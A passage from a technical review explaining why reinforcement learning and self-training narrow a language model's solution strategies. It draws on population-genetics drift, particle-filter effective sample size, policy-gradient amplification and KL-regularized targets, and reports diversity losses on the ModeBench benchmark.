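The equations so far assume an unlimited sample. With a finite one, drift can eliminate a strategy that the judge prefers. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated the probability that a gene variant with a given advantage eventually takes over. Kimura's version for animals counts two gene copies per individual. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the version with one copy each, which fits a training set of n samples:

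probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2ns))

Here p is the strategy's starting share and s is its selection coefficient. The formula assumes shares change only a little each round, so it suits mild preferences.

A strategy with a 5% advantage (s = 0.05) that starts as a single copy in a large sample has a probability of fixation of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so it still disappears about nine times in ten. It is most at risk in the first few rounds. Its advantage raises the expected number of copies in the next sample from 1 to 1.05, which lowers the chance of having none only from 37% to 35%.

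The advantage begins to matter once a strategy has several copies. The same strategy takes over about half the time if it starts with seven copies, and about 95% of the time if it starts with 30. These probabilities hardly depend on n when n is large, so a larger sample helps mainly because a strategy with a given share then starts with more copies.

A strong preference removes most of the early risk that a rare, preferred strategy is lost by chance. Under best-of-8 training, a strategy that always wins and starts with a share of 1/n will have, on average, about eight copies among n selected samples. The probability that it has none is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

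For weaker preferences, the product ns shows whether drift or selection matters more. When ns is well below one, the formula is approximately:

probability of fixation ≈ p + nsp(1 − p)

For example, with n = 100, s = 0.001 and a starting share of 10%, the preferred strategy has a 10.9% probability of taking over, compared with 10% if it had no advantage. With a preference this weak, chance decides nearly every outcome.

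When ns = 1, the preference has a clear effect but is far from decisive. If two strategies start out equally common, with n = 100 and s = 0.01, the preferred one replaces the other 73% of the time and is replaced by it 27% of the time. With n = 10,000 and the same s, the less preferred strategy has practically no chance of taking over.

In the example with four accepted attempts on each of 1,000 prompts, the effective n could be anywhere from 4 to 4,000. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8, ns would then be between 0.5 and 500. At the lower end, drift would matter about as much as the difference in pass rates. At the upper end, it would matter very little except for strategies with only a few copies. Without a measurement of the effective n, the fact that one strategy took over doesn't show that the judge preferred it.

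### Noisy and biased judges

Random errors by a judge usually weaken selection, but the effect depends on the type of error. Suppose a pass/fail judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, whatever their strategy. Two strategies with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8 then have acceptance rates of 0.81 and 0.72. Their ratio is still 1.125, so s stays at 0.125, but the developer gets fewer samples, which strengthens drift. If the judge instead accepts 30% of wrong answers, the acceptance rates become 0.93 and 0.86, and s falls to 0.08.

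*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO with a noisy judge in a simplified model with only good and bad outcomes. The direction of learning depends on J, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Accuracy rises toward 1 if J is positive, falls toward 0 if J is negative, and only drifts if J is zero.

Noise also weakens rankings. Goldberg and Deb describe a judge that compares two candidates and picks the better one with probability q. A rare, better strategy then grows by a factor of 2q per round. It doubles with a perfect judge, grows by 20% when q = 0.6, and stays level on average when q = 0.5. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg predict the slowdown for larger tournaments from the tournament size and the amount of noise. Their predictions were accurate on a simple test problem.

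In the earlier best-of-8 example, a score advantage of 0.1 standard deviations gave an s of about 0.15. Adding independent noise with the same spread as the original scores would reduce s to about 0.10. Moderate noise therefore delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

Errors that affect a whole round are harder to average out, because the same judge scores every attempt in the round and sampling more attempts doesn't help. For example, a developer might retrain the reward model between rounds, so that its preference for a strategy goes up and down. In one of Kimura's examples of a fluctuating advantage, a gene variant starts with a 1% share of a very large population, and its average advantage is a tenth of the variance of that advantage between generations. The variant takes over only about 3% of the time, although with a constant advantage it would be almost certain to take over.

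A judge's bias can favor one of two equally good strategies, with the same mathematical effect as a real difference in quality. Suppose two methods reach the right answer equally often, one using tables and the other equations. If a checker rejects one in ten correct table solutions because it misreads their layout, but accepts every correct equation solution, the ratio of equation to table solutions grows by 11% per round (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). Starting from equal shares, equations would make up about 89% of attempts after 20 rounds if the error persisted.

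Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the theorem by Ferbach and colleagues to curators who disagree. Some choose outputs according to users' true preferences, while others choose according to a different reward, perhaps because a competitor has paid them to sabotage the model. The average true reward still rises to its maximum if the two rewards have a nonnegative covariance, meaning that outputs the second group favors don't tend to be ones that users dislike. If the covariance is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the true reward may rise and fall. They also show that mixing in real data isn't enough by itself to restore the guarantee.

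## What does particle-filter theory add?

The Wright–Fisher formulas assume that all n training samples count equally. A judge that gives graded scores breaks this assumption, because a few high-scoring samples can carry most of the training weight. Particle filters have the same problem, and statisticians have worked out how much unequal weights reduce variety in each round and how long it takes for all surviving samples to descend from one ancestor.

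### One step of a filter

Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, describe the general algorithm. For the vehicle with noisy sensors, a filter with n particles works like this:

1. Propose: move each guess forward at random, following a model of how vehicles move.
2. Weight: score each guess by how well it fits the newest sensor reading.
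3. Resample: draw n guesses with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Repeat: set all weights equal again and wait for the next reading.

Independent draws of this kind go by the name of multinomial resampling. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how unequal the weights are just before the draw:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose five particles have weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The weights sum to 10 and their squares sum to 40, so the ESS is 10²/40 = 2.5, equivalent to two and a half equally weighted particles. The ESS would be 5 if all five weights were equal and 1 if a single particle had all the weight.

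Under a pass/fail judge, every weight is 1 or 0, so the ESS is the number of passes. On the farm problem, that is the 4 accepted attempts counted earlier. The formula extends that count to graded scores. For large samples, the ESS is roughly n/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the weights after dividing them by their mean. If an attempt with reward r gets weight e^r, as in the curation model of Ferbach and colleagues, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ESS is about 37% of n. With a standard deviation of 2, it is under 2%.

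The ESS formula doesn't apply to GRPO. GRPO gives failed attempts negative weights, and the weights in each group sum to zero, so the ESS would be zero for any set of attempts.

### Two kinds of degeneracy

A filter that never resamples multiplies each particle's weights from all the steps so far, so small differences compound. If one of five particles fits each reading 1.5 times as well as the others, it holds 94% of the total weight after ten steps, and the ESS is down to 1.14. The other four particles then contribute almost nothing, a problem called weight degeneracy. Koskela and colleagues note that the variance of the resulting estimates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

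Resampling corrects uneven weights by replacing low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones, but some particles leave no descendants. When the filter resamples five particles with weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size (ESS) returns to 5, but on average only 2.6 of the old particles have any descendants. After enough steps, all the remaining particles descend from one early particle, which is called path degeneracy. Their recent steps differ because each copy moves at random, but they share the same early history.

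Resampling less often preserves more ancestors but lets the weights grow more unequal. A common compromise is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below some threshold, such as half the number of particles.

A self-training loop resamples in every round, since each new model learns from the selected samples of the previous one. The alternative is to draw one large batch from the original model and apply several rounds of scores to it at once. Two rounds of e^r weights double the spread of the exponents, so in the example with normally distributed rewards, the ESS would drop from 37% of the batch to under 2%. Repeated rounds avoid this drop by drawing new samples from the improved model, but they accumulate drift.

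### The link to genetics

Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights sum to one. Under multinomial resampling, a new particle picks parent i with probability wᵢ. Two new particles choose independently, so both pick parent i with probability wᵢ². Adding up over all possible parents gives:

probability that two new particles share a parent = Σwᵢ² = 1/ESS

For the five particles, this is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, or 1/2.5. With equal weights it is 1/n, the term that drives the loss of diversity in the Wright–Fisher model. The ESS therefore acts as the effective population size for that round. If the weights are unrelated to strategy, the earlier formula becomes:

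expected new diversity = (1 − 1/ESS) × H

A judge might score solutions on clear handwriting-style layout and give equation and table solutions the same spread of scores. It would still speed up drift without favoring either method, because fewer samples would determine the next policy. If the judge does favor one method, the 1/ESS identity still holds, but the diversity formula doesn't, because selection then causes part of the change.

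When the ESS varies between rounds, low values dominate the loss of diversity. Nine rounds with an ESS of 1,000 and one with an ESS of 10 reduce expected diversity by 11%, and the single low round causes nearly all of that loss. Ten rounds with a constant ESS of about 92 would have the same effect. The average ESS is 901, so a developer who reports only the average could miss the round with low ESS.

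### How long until a common ancestor?

The family tree of a filter's surviving particles has a characteristic shape. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, divide it into a trunk, the single line of ancestry that all survivors share, and a crown of recent branches. They wanted to know how much memory the tree needs. Storing every particle from T steps takes T × n slots. Jacob and colleagues prove that the surviving tree needs, on average, at most

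T + C × n log n

slots, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on T or n. The expected distance back to the common ancestor is also at most a constant times n log n, however long the filter has been running. Their simulations of plankton populations, with up to 1,000 steps, fit this pattern. The size of the crown leveled off over time, and its size per particle grew with the logarithm of n.

The proofs require multinomial resampling and an upper and a lower limit on the weights. The resampling method matters because systematic resampling, which is less random, gives every particle exactly one copy when the weights are equal, so path degeneracy never occurs.

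Koskela and colleagues describe the tree in more detail. They follow a small group of particles backward in time and show that, as n grows, the group's ancestry converges to Kingman's coalescent, the standard model of family trees in population genetics. In this model, every pair of lineages merges at the same rate, independently of the others. The only adjustment is that each round counts as 1/ESS units of time in expectation, so rounds with very unequal weights count for more time than rounds with equal ones.

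The waiting times follow from counting pairs. With k lineages there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the next merger takes 2/(k(k − 1)) units of time on average. Adding these up for a group of j particles gives 2(1 − 1/j) units. Under neutral resampling, where all weights are equal, one unit is n rounds:

average rounds to a common ancestor ≈ 2n(1 − 1/j)

In a filter with n particles, two particles take an average of about n rounds to trace back to a common ancestor, ten take 1.8n, and a large group takes close to 2n, which matches the Wright–Fisher model's average time until one strategy remains. For a large group, about half of that time passes while only two lineages are left. The time also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.08n for large groups. With n = 100, the average is about 200 rounds and the standard deviation about 108.

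If n is 1,000 but the ESS stays at 250, the average drops from 2,000 rounds to about 500. The proven bounds are much looser than this estimate. If weights can range from half to twice a reference value, the theorem by Koskela and colleagues guarantees only that the average is between about 1/16 and 16 times the neutral figure, even in the most favorable case for its other assumption.

Simulations suggest that the simple scaling holds more widely. Koskela and colleagues ran filters with 8,192 particles on a signal that violated their assumptions, using four resampling methods. The time to a common ancestor scaled with n as predicted, even for all 8,192 particles together, a case the theorem doesn't cover. With equal weights, the upper bound by Jacob and colleagues is about 660,000 steps for a filter of this size, compared with about 16,000 in the coalescent.

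In *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020) relax the earlier assumptions, showing that one main condition is enough: mergers of three or more lineages must become negligible compared with mergers of two as n grows. They verify it for several of the less random resampling methods that practitioners prefer. In *Weak Convergence of Non-neutral Genealogies to Kingman's Coalescent*, Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2021) extend the result from the state of the tree at chosen moments to its whole history, including the time to the common ancestor.

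The condition on mergers can fail in a training loop. If one sample receives a tenth of all the training weight in every round, many lineages merge into it at once no matter how large n is, so a larger batch does little to preserve ancestry.

### Filters that write answers

The theory fits most closely when a language model generates text without being trained further. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) treats each partial solution to a math problem as a particle. The language model writes the next step of every solution, and a process reward model scores the unfinished reasoning. The filter then resamples the partial solutions, using weights based on those scores, and the process repeats. Because the resampling is random, lower-scoring solutions can survive, which helps when the scores are wrong, whereas beam search,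 the closest alternative, always keeps the top-scoring ones.

Puri and colleagues report that accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation under particle filtering than under deterministic search. With four particles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher on math problems than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

Such filters can commit to a line of reasoning too early. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a process reward model's scores for partial solutions with the measured chance that the finished solution would be correct. The scores were too high, and early in a solution, when there was little evidence either way, they differed enough to concentrate the weight on a few particles. Runs with a higher ESS tended to be more accurate.

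Their correction, entropic particle filtering, monitors the spread of the weights and flattens them when it becomes too narrow. During the first half of the solution, whenever the ESS is at most n/2, the filter divides the scores by a temperature:

temperature = (n/ESS) × (1 − fraction of steps completed)

In the five-particle example, n/ESS is 2, so the filter starts by halving the scores, which amounts to taking the square root of each weight. This lowers the leading particle's share from 60% to 38% and raises the ESS from 2.5 to about 4.2.

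The results were mixed. Giannone and colleagues tested the filters on AIME, an American math competition, and averaged accuracy over budgets from 2 to 32 particles. On the 2025 problems, the correction raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model from 19.8% to 25.1%. On the 2024 problems, it made no real difference (21.0%, compared with 21.6% for the plain filter), and the plain filter did better when the average gave more weight to small budgets.

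The correction helped more when solutions could be longer. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.9% on the 2025 problems with the corrected filter and 26.6% with the plain one. At 4,000 tokens, the plain filter was slightly ahead. The plain filter also converged on shorter answers, while the corrected filter produced both short and much longer ones.

A high ESS can also be misleading. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, point out that ordinary resampling sets all weights equal, which raises the ESS to its maximum just as lineages disappear. They tested a filter whose weights come from the language model's own probabilities on a set of math problems. On average, 13.0 distinct solutions remained among the 32 particles at the end.

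A gentler method, which lets the weights stay unequal within a fixed ratio, left 15.2. In 13 of 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, it raised the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 solutions was correct. Accuracy rose less consistently when the filter picked its final answer by weight, because correct solutions didn't tend to have higher weights.

The same problem occurs in training, where duplicated rows inflate the effective sample size (ESS) of a file. The relevant ESS is calculated from the weights before resampling, or from a count that merges the duplicates.

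### Guarantees and limits

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove how closely such a filter can match an ideal target. For math problems, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, the same one that Kruszewski and colleagues use in training. For a solution with H steps, the error is at most:

H × √(C(D + 1)/n)

The error is the largest difference between the filter's and the target's probabilities for any set of answers. C limits how much more likely a single step can become once we know the answer will be correct. D measures how far the step scores are from the true chances of success, and is zero for a perfect scorer.

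The guarantee requires many particles. With ten steps, C = 2 and a perfect scorer, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 20,000 particles. With 32 particles, the formula gives a bound of 2.5, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. The error in real filters may be much smaller than the bound.

Golowich and colleagues show that even with a perfect scorer, the standard filter needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of H, so a solution four times as long needs at least about twice as many. This is odd because, with a perfect scorer, picking each next step in proportion to its probability times its score is exact with just one particle. The filter's extra error comes from competition between particles during resampling. A modified filter avoids it by accepting or rejecting each new step separately.

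Imperfect scores also limit how few particles a filter can use. If the scores can be wrong by a factor of up to about 20 and the number of steps H is large enough, any filter that chooses its current particles without using later scores needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles to reliably cover the target. This bound grows extremely slowly and is only about 1 for 10,000 steps, so the result matters more for theory than for present filters.

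Golowich and colleagues ran controlled tests with a small language model where they knew the target exactly. The filter's error rose with both C and D, or close substitutes for them. On ten math problems, however, accuracy was often higher when the scores matched the true chances less closely. They suspect that with sharper scores, the filter removes more wrong solutions but also misses some kinds of correct ones. If so, a filter, like a training loop, can become more accurate while covering fewer correct strategies.

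### Where training differs

In a particle filter, a particle that is not copied during resampling is lost completely. But a language model usually keeps some probability on a strategy that was missing from its latest training sample, because updates are small and learning carries over between prompts. The strategy is therefore not necessarily lost, though whether it can return after becoming very rare is a separate question.

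Ancestry is also less literal in training. Every gradient update combines many samples, so an attempt in the next round has no single parent. The coalescent times apply to a loop that copies its samples perfectly, so they are at best a rough guide for a neural network, which may smooth or sharpen what it copies.

A particle filter that tracks a vehicle receives a new sensor reading at every step, and adding particles brings its estimate closer to the correct distribution. A self-training loop applies much the same judge in every round, so adding samples reduces the drift but doesn't bring the policy closer to any correct distribution.

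All the language-model filters above keep the model's weights fixed, so variety lost on one problem doesn't affect the next. They therefore can't be used to test how well the ESS predicts the loss of variety in training. A direct test would compare the ESS of a round's training weights with the effective n measured by repeating that round. An effective n well above the ESS would mean that small updates or generalization preserve variety, while one well below it would point to duplicated samples or copying errors by the network.

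## Why do equally good strategies fail to survive side by side?

When a judge accepts two strategies equally often, selection does not change their ratio, but drift from finite sampling shifts it randomly. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, also increases the share of whichever strategy is already more common, and would do so even with unlimited samples.

### How the commoner strategy gains

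*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this force in a simple setting. A policy chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training moves the logits in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, in tiny steps and without sampling noise.

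Raising outcome 1's logit by a small amount ε raises its probability by εp₁(1 − p₁) and lowers every other probability pₖ by εp₁pₖ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives ε × p₁ × (reward of outcome 1 − average reward). The bracket is the outcome's advantage, a₁, so its logit rises at the rate p₁a₁. The log of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so:

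rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose a model correctly solves a problem with equations in 30% of attempts and with tables in 20%, and gets the other 50% wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, both strategies have an advantage of 0.5. The logit for equations rises at a rate of 0.15 and the logit for tables at 0.10, so equations become more common relative to tables even though both earn the same reward.

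Fine-tuning on accepted samples starts the same way. The accepted set is 60% equations and 40% tables, and the first small training step pushes each logit by the difference between its share of that set and its current probability, which is 0.3 for equations and 0.2 for tables, the same 3:2 ratio as before. But fine-tuning keeps using the same set, so the push disappears once the model matches the 60:40 split. A policy-gradient method draws a new batch after each step, from a policy that now favors equations slightly more. Fine-tuning therefore preserves the ratio on average only if it continues until the model matches the data. If it stops after a few steps, it can act like a policy gradient.

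*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) used a toy problem with 50 actions, two of which earned a reward, to compare REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with an objective that maximized the sum of the log-probabilities of the two rewarded actions. When training started with most of the probability on a few actions, the second objective made the rewarded actions equally likely within ten steps, while REINFORCE favored the one that was more likely at the start.

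The second objective counts each rewarded action once, however often the policy produces it. This is like training on one copy of each strategy, so a 60:40 split between two strategies would become 50:50. Refitting on all accepted samples would keep the split at 60:40.

Penalizing failures doesn't counteract the tendency toward a single strategy. In the equation by Sinha and colleagues, rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure give the same advantages, and therefore the same rates, as rewards of 1 and 0. In a toy problem by Nguyen and colleagues, penalizing one wrong action in an already concentrated policy made the most likely action more likely and the others less likely, including a correct one.

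### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. They argue that once one strategy becomes more likely than another, training reinforces it more, so the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. This argument treats the advantage (an output's reward minus the average reward) as constant, but under a pass/fail judge, a passing output's advantage shrinks as the model passes more often.

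Suppose every correct answer is worth 1 and there is a single wrong answer, with probability q and reward 0. The average reward is 1 − q, so each correct strategy has an advantage of q, and:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = q(p₁ − p₂)

The error rate falls at the same time. The log of any probability changes at the rate of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average rate of all logits. The wrong answer's logit changes at −q(1 − q). If S is the sum of the squared shares of the correct strategies, the weighted average is qS − q²(1 − q), which gives:

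rate of change of log(1/q) = q((1 − q)² + S)

Dividing the first rate by the second shows how much the ratio widens for a given improvement in accuracy:

d log(p₁/p₂) / d log(1/q) = (p₁ − p₂) / ((1 − q)² + S)

The factor q cancels, as does anything that speeds up all updates on the prompt equally, such as a higher learning rate or GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At the example's starting point, the right-hand side is 0.1/(0.25 + 0.13) ≈ 0.26, so cutting the error rate by 1% widens the ratio by about 0.26%.

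This system has an exact solution because the sum of the logits and the difference between e^(−logit) for the two correct strategies both stay constant. As the error rate falls from 50% to 5%, the ratio of equations to tables grows from 1.5 to 2.74. Tables still rise from 20% to 25% of all attempts, but equations rise from 30% to 70%. Pairwise diversity among correct attempts falls from 0.48 to 0.39.

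The assumption of a single wrong answer matters a great deal. With several, the term (1 − q)² is divided by the effective number of wrong answers. If there are very many rare ones, their logits hardly move, and errors become rarer almost entirely because the correct logits rise, which favors the leader:

| Error rate | Equations : tables, one wrong answer | Equations : tables, very many wrong answers |
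|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 |
| 5% | 73 : 27 | 94 : 6 |
| 1% | 83 : 17 | 99 : 1 |
| 0.1% | 93 : 7 | 99.9 : 0.1 |

Suppose a real training run ended with two strategies at a ratio of 99:1 and an error rate of 5%. On a logarithmic scale, amplification would explain about a seventh of the change in the ratio if only one wrong answer were possible, and a little over half if very many were. The rest would have to come from sampling noise, shared parameters or a hidden preference in the judge.

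Under this objective, two exactly equal strategies would stay equal, but any initial lead grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. Collapse is therefore inevitable only in that limit. The leading strategy's advantage also approaches zero, so the ratio between the two grows as a power of training time, not exponentially, and a run that stops at 95% accuracy may keep both.

Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds whatever entropy bonus (which rewards randomness) or KL penalty (which discourages moving away from a reference model) the developer uses, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding either one to the objective changes it and adds a term to the equation.

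One experiment gave equal rewards for two outcomes on a grid, where 35 paths led to outcome A and seven led to outcome B. A model trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end it reached A nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among the 42 paths would have led to A 83% of the time, so training favored A well beyond its initial advantage in number of paths. The runs used sampled batches, so random drift may have contributed.

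### From a small lead to a single survivor

Lochab and colleagues combine this force with sampling noise. Because the RLVR objective is indifferent among correct answers, it doesn't oppose a shift toward any of them. They describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A strategy with share p appears K × p times on average among K attempts, and chance makes the counts uneven even when the shares are equal.
2. Every correct attempt gets the same advantage, so a strategy's total push on the model grows with its count.
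3. The log-ratio of two correct strategies therefore grows on average by learning rate × advantage × K × (p₁ − p₂) per update.
4. A strategy with a share far below 1/K rarely appears in a batch. It then gets no push of its own and shrinks as the others grow.

The third step is Sinha and colleagues' equation for equal rewards. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the collapse accelerates as the gap widens, but this too holds only if the advantage doesn't shrink faster than the gap grows.

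With K = 8, the threshold is a share of 12.5%. A strategy with a 1% share appears only about once every 13 updates on that prompt. Its average push declines smoothly as its share falls past 1/K, so Lochab and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a strategy this rare can't recover. Below the threshold, the push comes from the occasional batches that happen to include the strategy, so chance has more influence on whether it survives.

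A controlled experiment used a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. It ran GRPO for 300 updates with five random seeds from each of three starting mixes. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, every run collapsed toward one of them. One output became dominant in three runs, and each of the other two did so in one. Without noise, equal shares would have stayed equal, so chance must have determined which output became dominant.

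When the correct outputs started at a ratio of 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the most common one won all five runs from each start. If only drift were acting, its chance of winning would equal its starting share of the correct outputs, which was 57% in the first case and 41% in the second. It would then win all ten runs only about once in 1,500 tries. This is good evidence that a systematic force also acted. The collapse was incomplete after 300 updates. Entropy among correct outputs was about 16% of its maximum in the 4:2:1 runs and 32% in the 1.5:1.2:1 runs.

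### When prompts share parameters

In these toy models, the narrowing stops on a prompt once the policy solves it, because the advantage is then zero. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and hard prompts continue to produce nonzero advantages. If the weights that determine whether the model uses equations or tables are common to all prompts, updates from hard prompts can also shift the mix on prompts it has already solved, so the narrowing could continue there.

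Nguyen and colleagues approximate this influence as a change in log-probability. Training on one answer changes the log-probability of another by the product of the learning rate, the advantage, and the dot product of the two answers' gradients. If all those dot products were zero, training on one problem would not affect the model's answers to any other.

Computing the dot products for a language model takes too much computation, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the changes in probability instead. Before training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model from Alibaba, they sampled four answers to each training problem. As GRPO training went on, each update changed the probabilities of these answers more, and the correct ones became less likely. The growing changes suggest that the gradients of different problems were becoming more alike, although larger updates could also contribute.

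The same model family can solve problems by writing Python code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and code gradually disappeared during training. Code also disappeared on Minerva, a set of test problems where it had been more accurate. Selection on the training problems could have started the shift, but shared parameters extended it to problems where selection would have favored code. Because the two methods were not equally good, this case shows how a preference spreads between problems but does not explain why one of two equally good methods disappears.

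### Is the target itself too narrow?

A rival diagnosis is that training succeeds in reaching its target, and that the target has little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study training that maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before training. The best possible policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). For any two outputs:

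target ratio = reference ratio × e^(reward difference/β)

With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 between two methods multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so nearly all of the target distribution falls on one method. Ferbach and colleagues found the same separation after many rounds of curation.

When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, so the target ratio equals the reference ratio for any value of β. If the reference model splits its correct answers 97:3, so does the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, because weakening the penalty doesn't raise the rare answer's share of the correct answers. But a model that started at 60:40 would end at 60:40 if it reached the target. With exactly equal rewards, a narrow target can therefore explain why a trained model has little variety, but not why it has less than the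 model it started from.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes how a KL penalty breaks the tie among policies that are always correct under a pass/fail judge. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the base model conditioned on correctness. This is the filtered distribution of Kruszewski and colleagues, which keeps the base model's ratios among correct answers.

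However, the model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. A language model generates one token at a time, while the filter depends on the complete answer. Memorizing a single correct answer is much easier than adjusting every token choice so that all correct answers keep their proportions. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, a policy with 98% accuracy that is far from the filtered distribution scores better on the objective than one with 93% accuracy that is close to it.

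Dymetman illustrates the problem using sequences of three tokens. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first token equals its last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model can base its last token only on the middle one. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β = 0.1, it put 97% on 0, 0, 0 alone.

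The limited memory can explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A model that always copies the previous token is always correct and can still start with any of the three tokens. If it chooses the three sequences in the base model's proportions, it has a smaller KL penalty than a model that writes only zeros, so it scores higher on the objective. The final collapse must therefore come from the path training took.

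A further test by Dymetman supports this reading. A model that conditions on both previous tokens can represent the filtered distribution, yet gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly over the 27 sequences, so sampling noise did not cause the collapse. The most likely remaining cause is the factor p in the policy gradient, which can give some sequences a large lead in probability before the weak KL penalty has much effect.

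### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations make different predictions about which strategy wins and what would slow its takeover:

| Explanation | Likely winner | Change that should reduce the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Random, with odds equal to the starting shares | More independent samples per update |
| Policy-gradient amplification | The strategy that was most common at the start | Refitting on accepted samples until the model matches them |
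| Shared parameters | The strategy that gains most across all prompts | Training on one prompt at a time |
| Narrow target | The strategy with the highest score, or the reference model's favorite | Exactly equal scores, a larger β or a more varied reference model |
| Limited model class | The strategy that is easiest to represent | A model that can represent the filtered distribution |

Drift and amplification are the easiest to separate. Researchers could repeat a run from the same starting model with many seeds, at both K = 8 and K = 512. If drift dominates, the winner should vary between seeds, and the narrowing should be slower at the larger K. If amplification dominates, the initial leader should keep winning, and the ratio should follow the error rate at about the same pace for both values of K.

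If a narrow target explains the loss of diversity, two runs with the same reference model, rewards and β should end with the same ratio of strategies, even if one starts at 60:40 and the other at 40:60. If amplification explains it, each run should favor whichever strategy was more common at its start, at least while the KL penalty is weak.

The controlled experiment by Lochab and colleagues used no KL penalty, and the policy could represent any mix of the three correct outputs, so neither a KL target nor a limited model class can explain that collapse. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the KL penalty in their GRPO runs on language models, but those runs don't separate the effects of drift, amplification, the judge's preferences and shared parameters.

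## What do training experiments show?

The equations and small simulations so far predict that a self-training loop narrows a model's strategies, but they leave open how much a real language model loses. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured this with ModeBench, their benchmark whose checker identifies the strategy behind each correct answer. It has five tasks:

| Task | What the model writes | What counts as a strategy | Known strategies per problem (average) |
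|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Colors for the blank vertices of a graph | The coloring | 6 |
| Countdown | An arithmetic expression that reaches a target number | The structure of the calculation | 5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The four factors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of operations that solves an equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
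| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients within nutrition limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

For each task, the researchers trained models on 384 problems and tested them on 128 others. Each update used 16 attempts at one problem, and eight passes over the training problems gave 3,072 updates. They repeated the runs with five random seeds.

The experiments used three RLVR methods: GRPO, Dr.GRPO (which omits dividing by the standard deviation) and MaxRL (which gives correct attempts more weight when they are rare). In the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the most extreme case, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward.

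The methods are closely related, so those 15 comparisons are not independent confirmations. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL move the policy in the same average direction at different speeds.

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost the most diversity. Under GRPO and Dr.GRPO, its average pairwise diversity fell by about 99%, compared with 51% to 65% for Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. A lower learning rate may have limited the loss in Qwen2.5-3B, but Falcon3-1B was trained at the same rate as Qwen2.5-0.5B. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these losses. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new attempts per problem on two of the tasks, diversity was lower after Dr.GRPO training in all three models and with every seed.

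### The loss spreads between problems

The test problems never appeared in training, so any loss on them must have come through the model's shared parameters. Dr.GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some pass and others fail. In the Python runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, just 1.5% of the groups met that condition, leaving about 46 useful updates out of 3,072.

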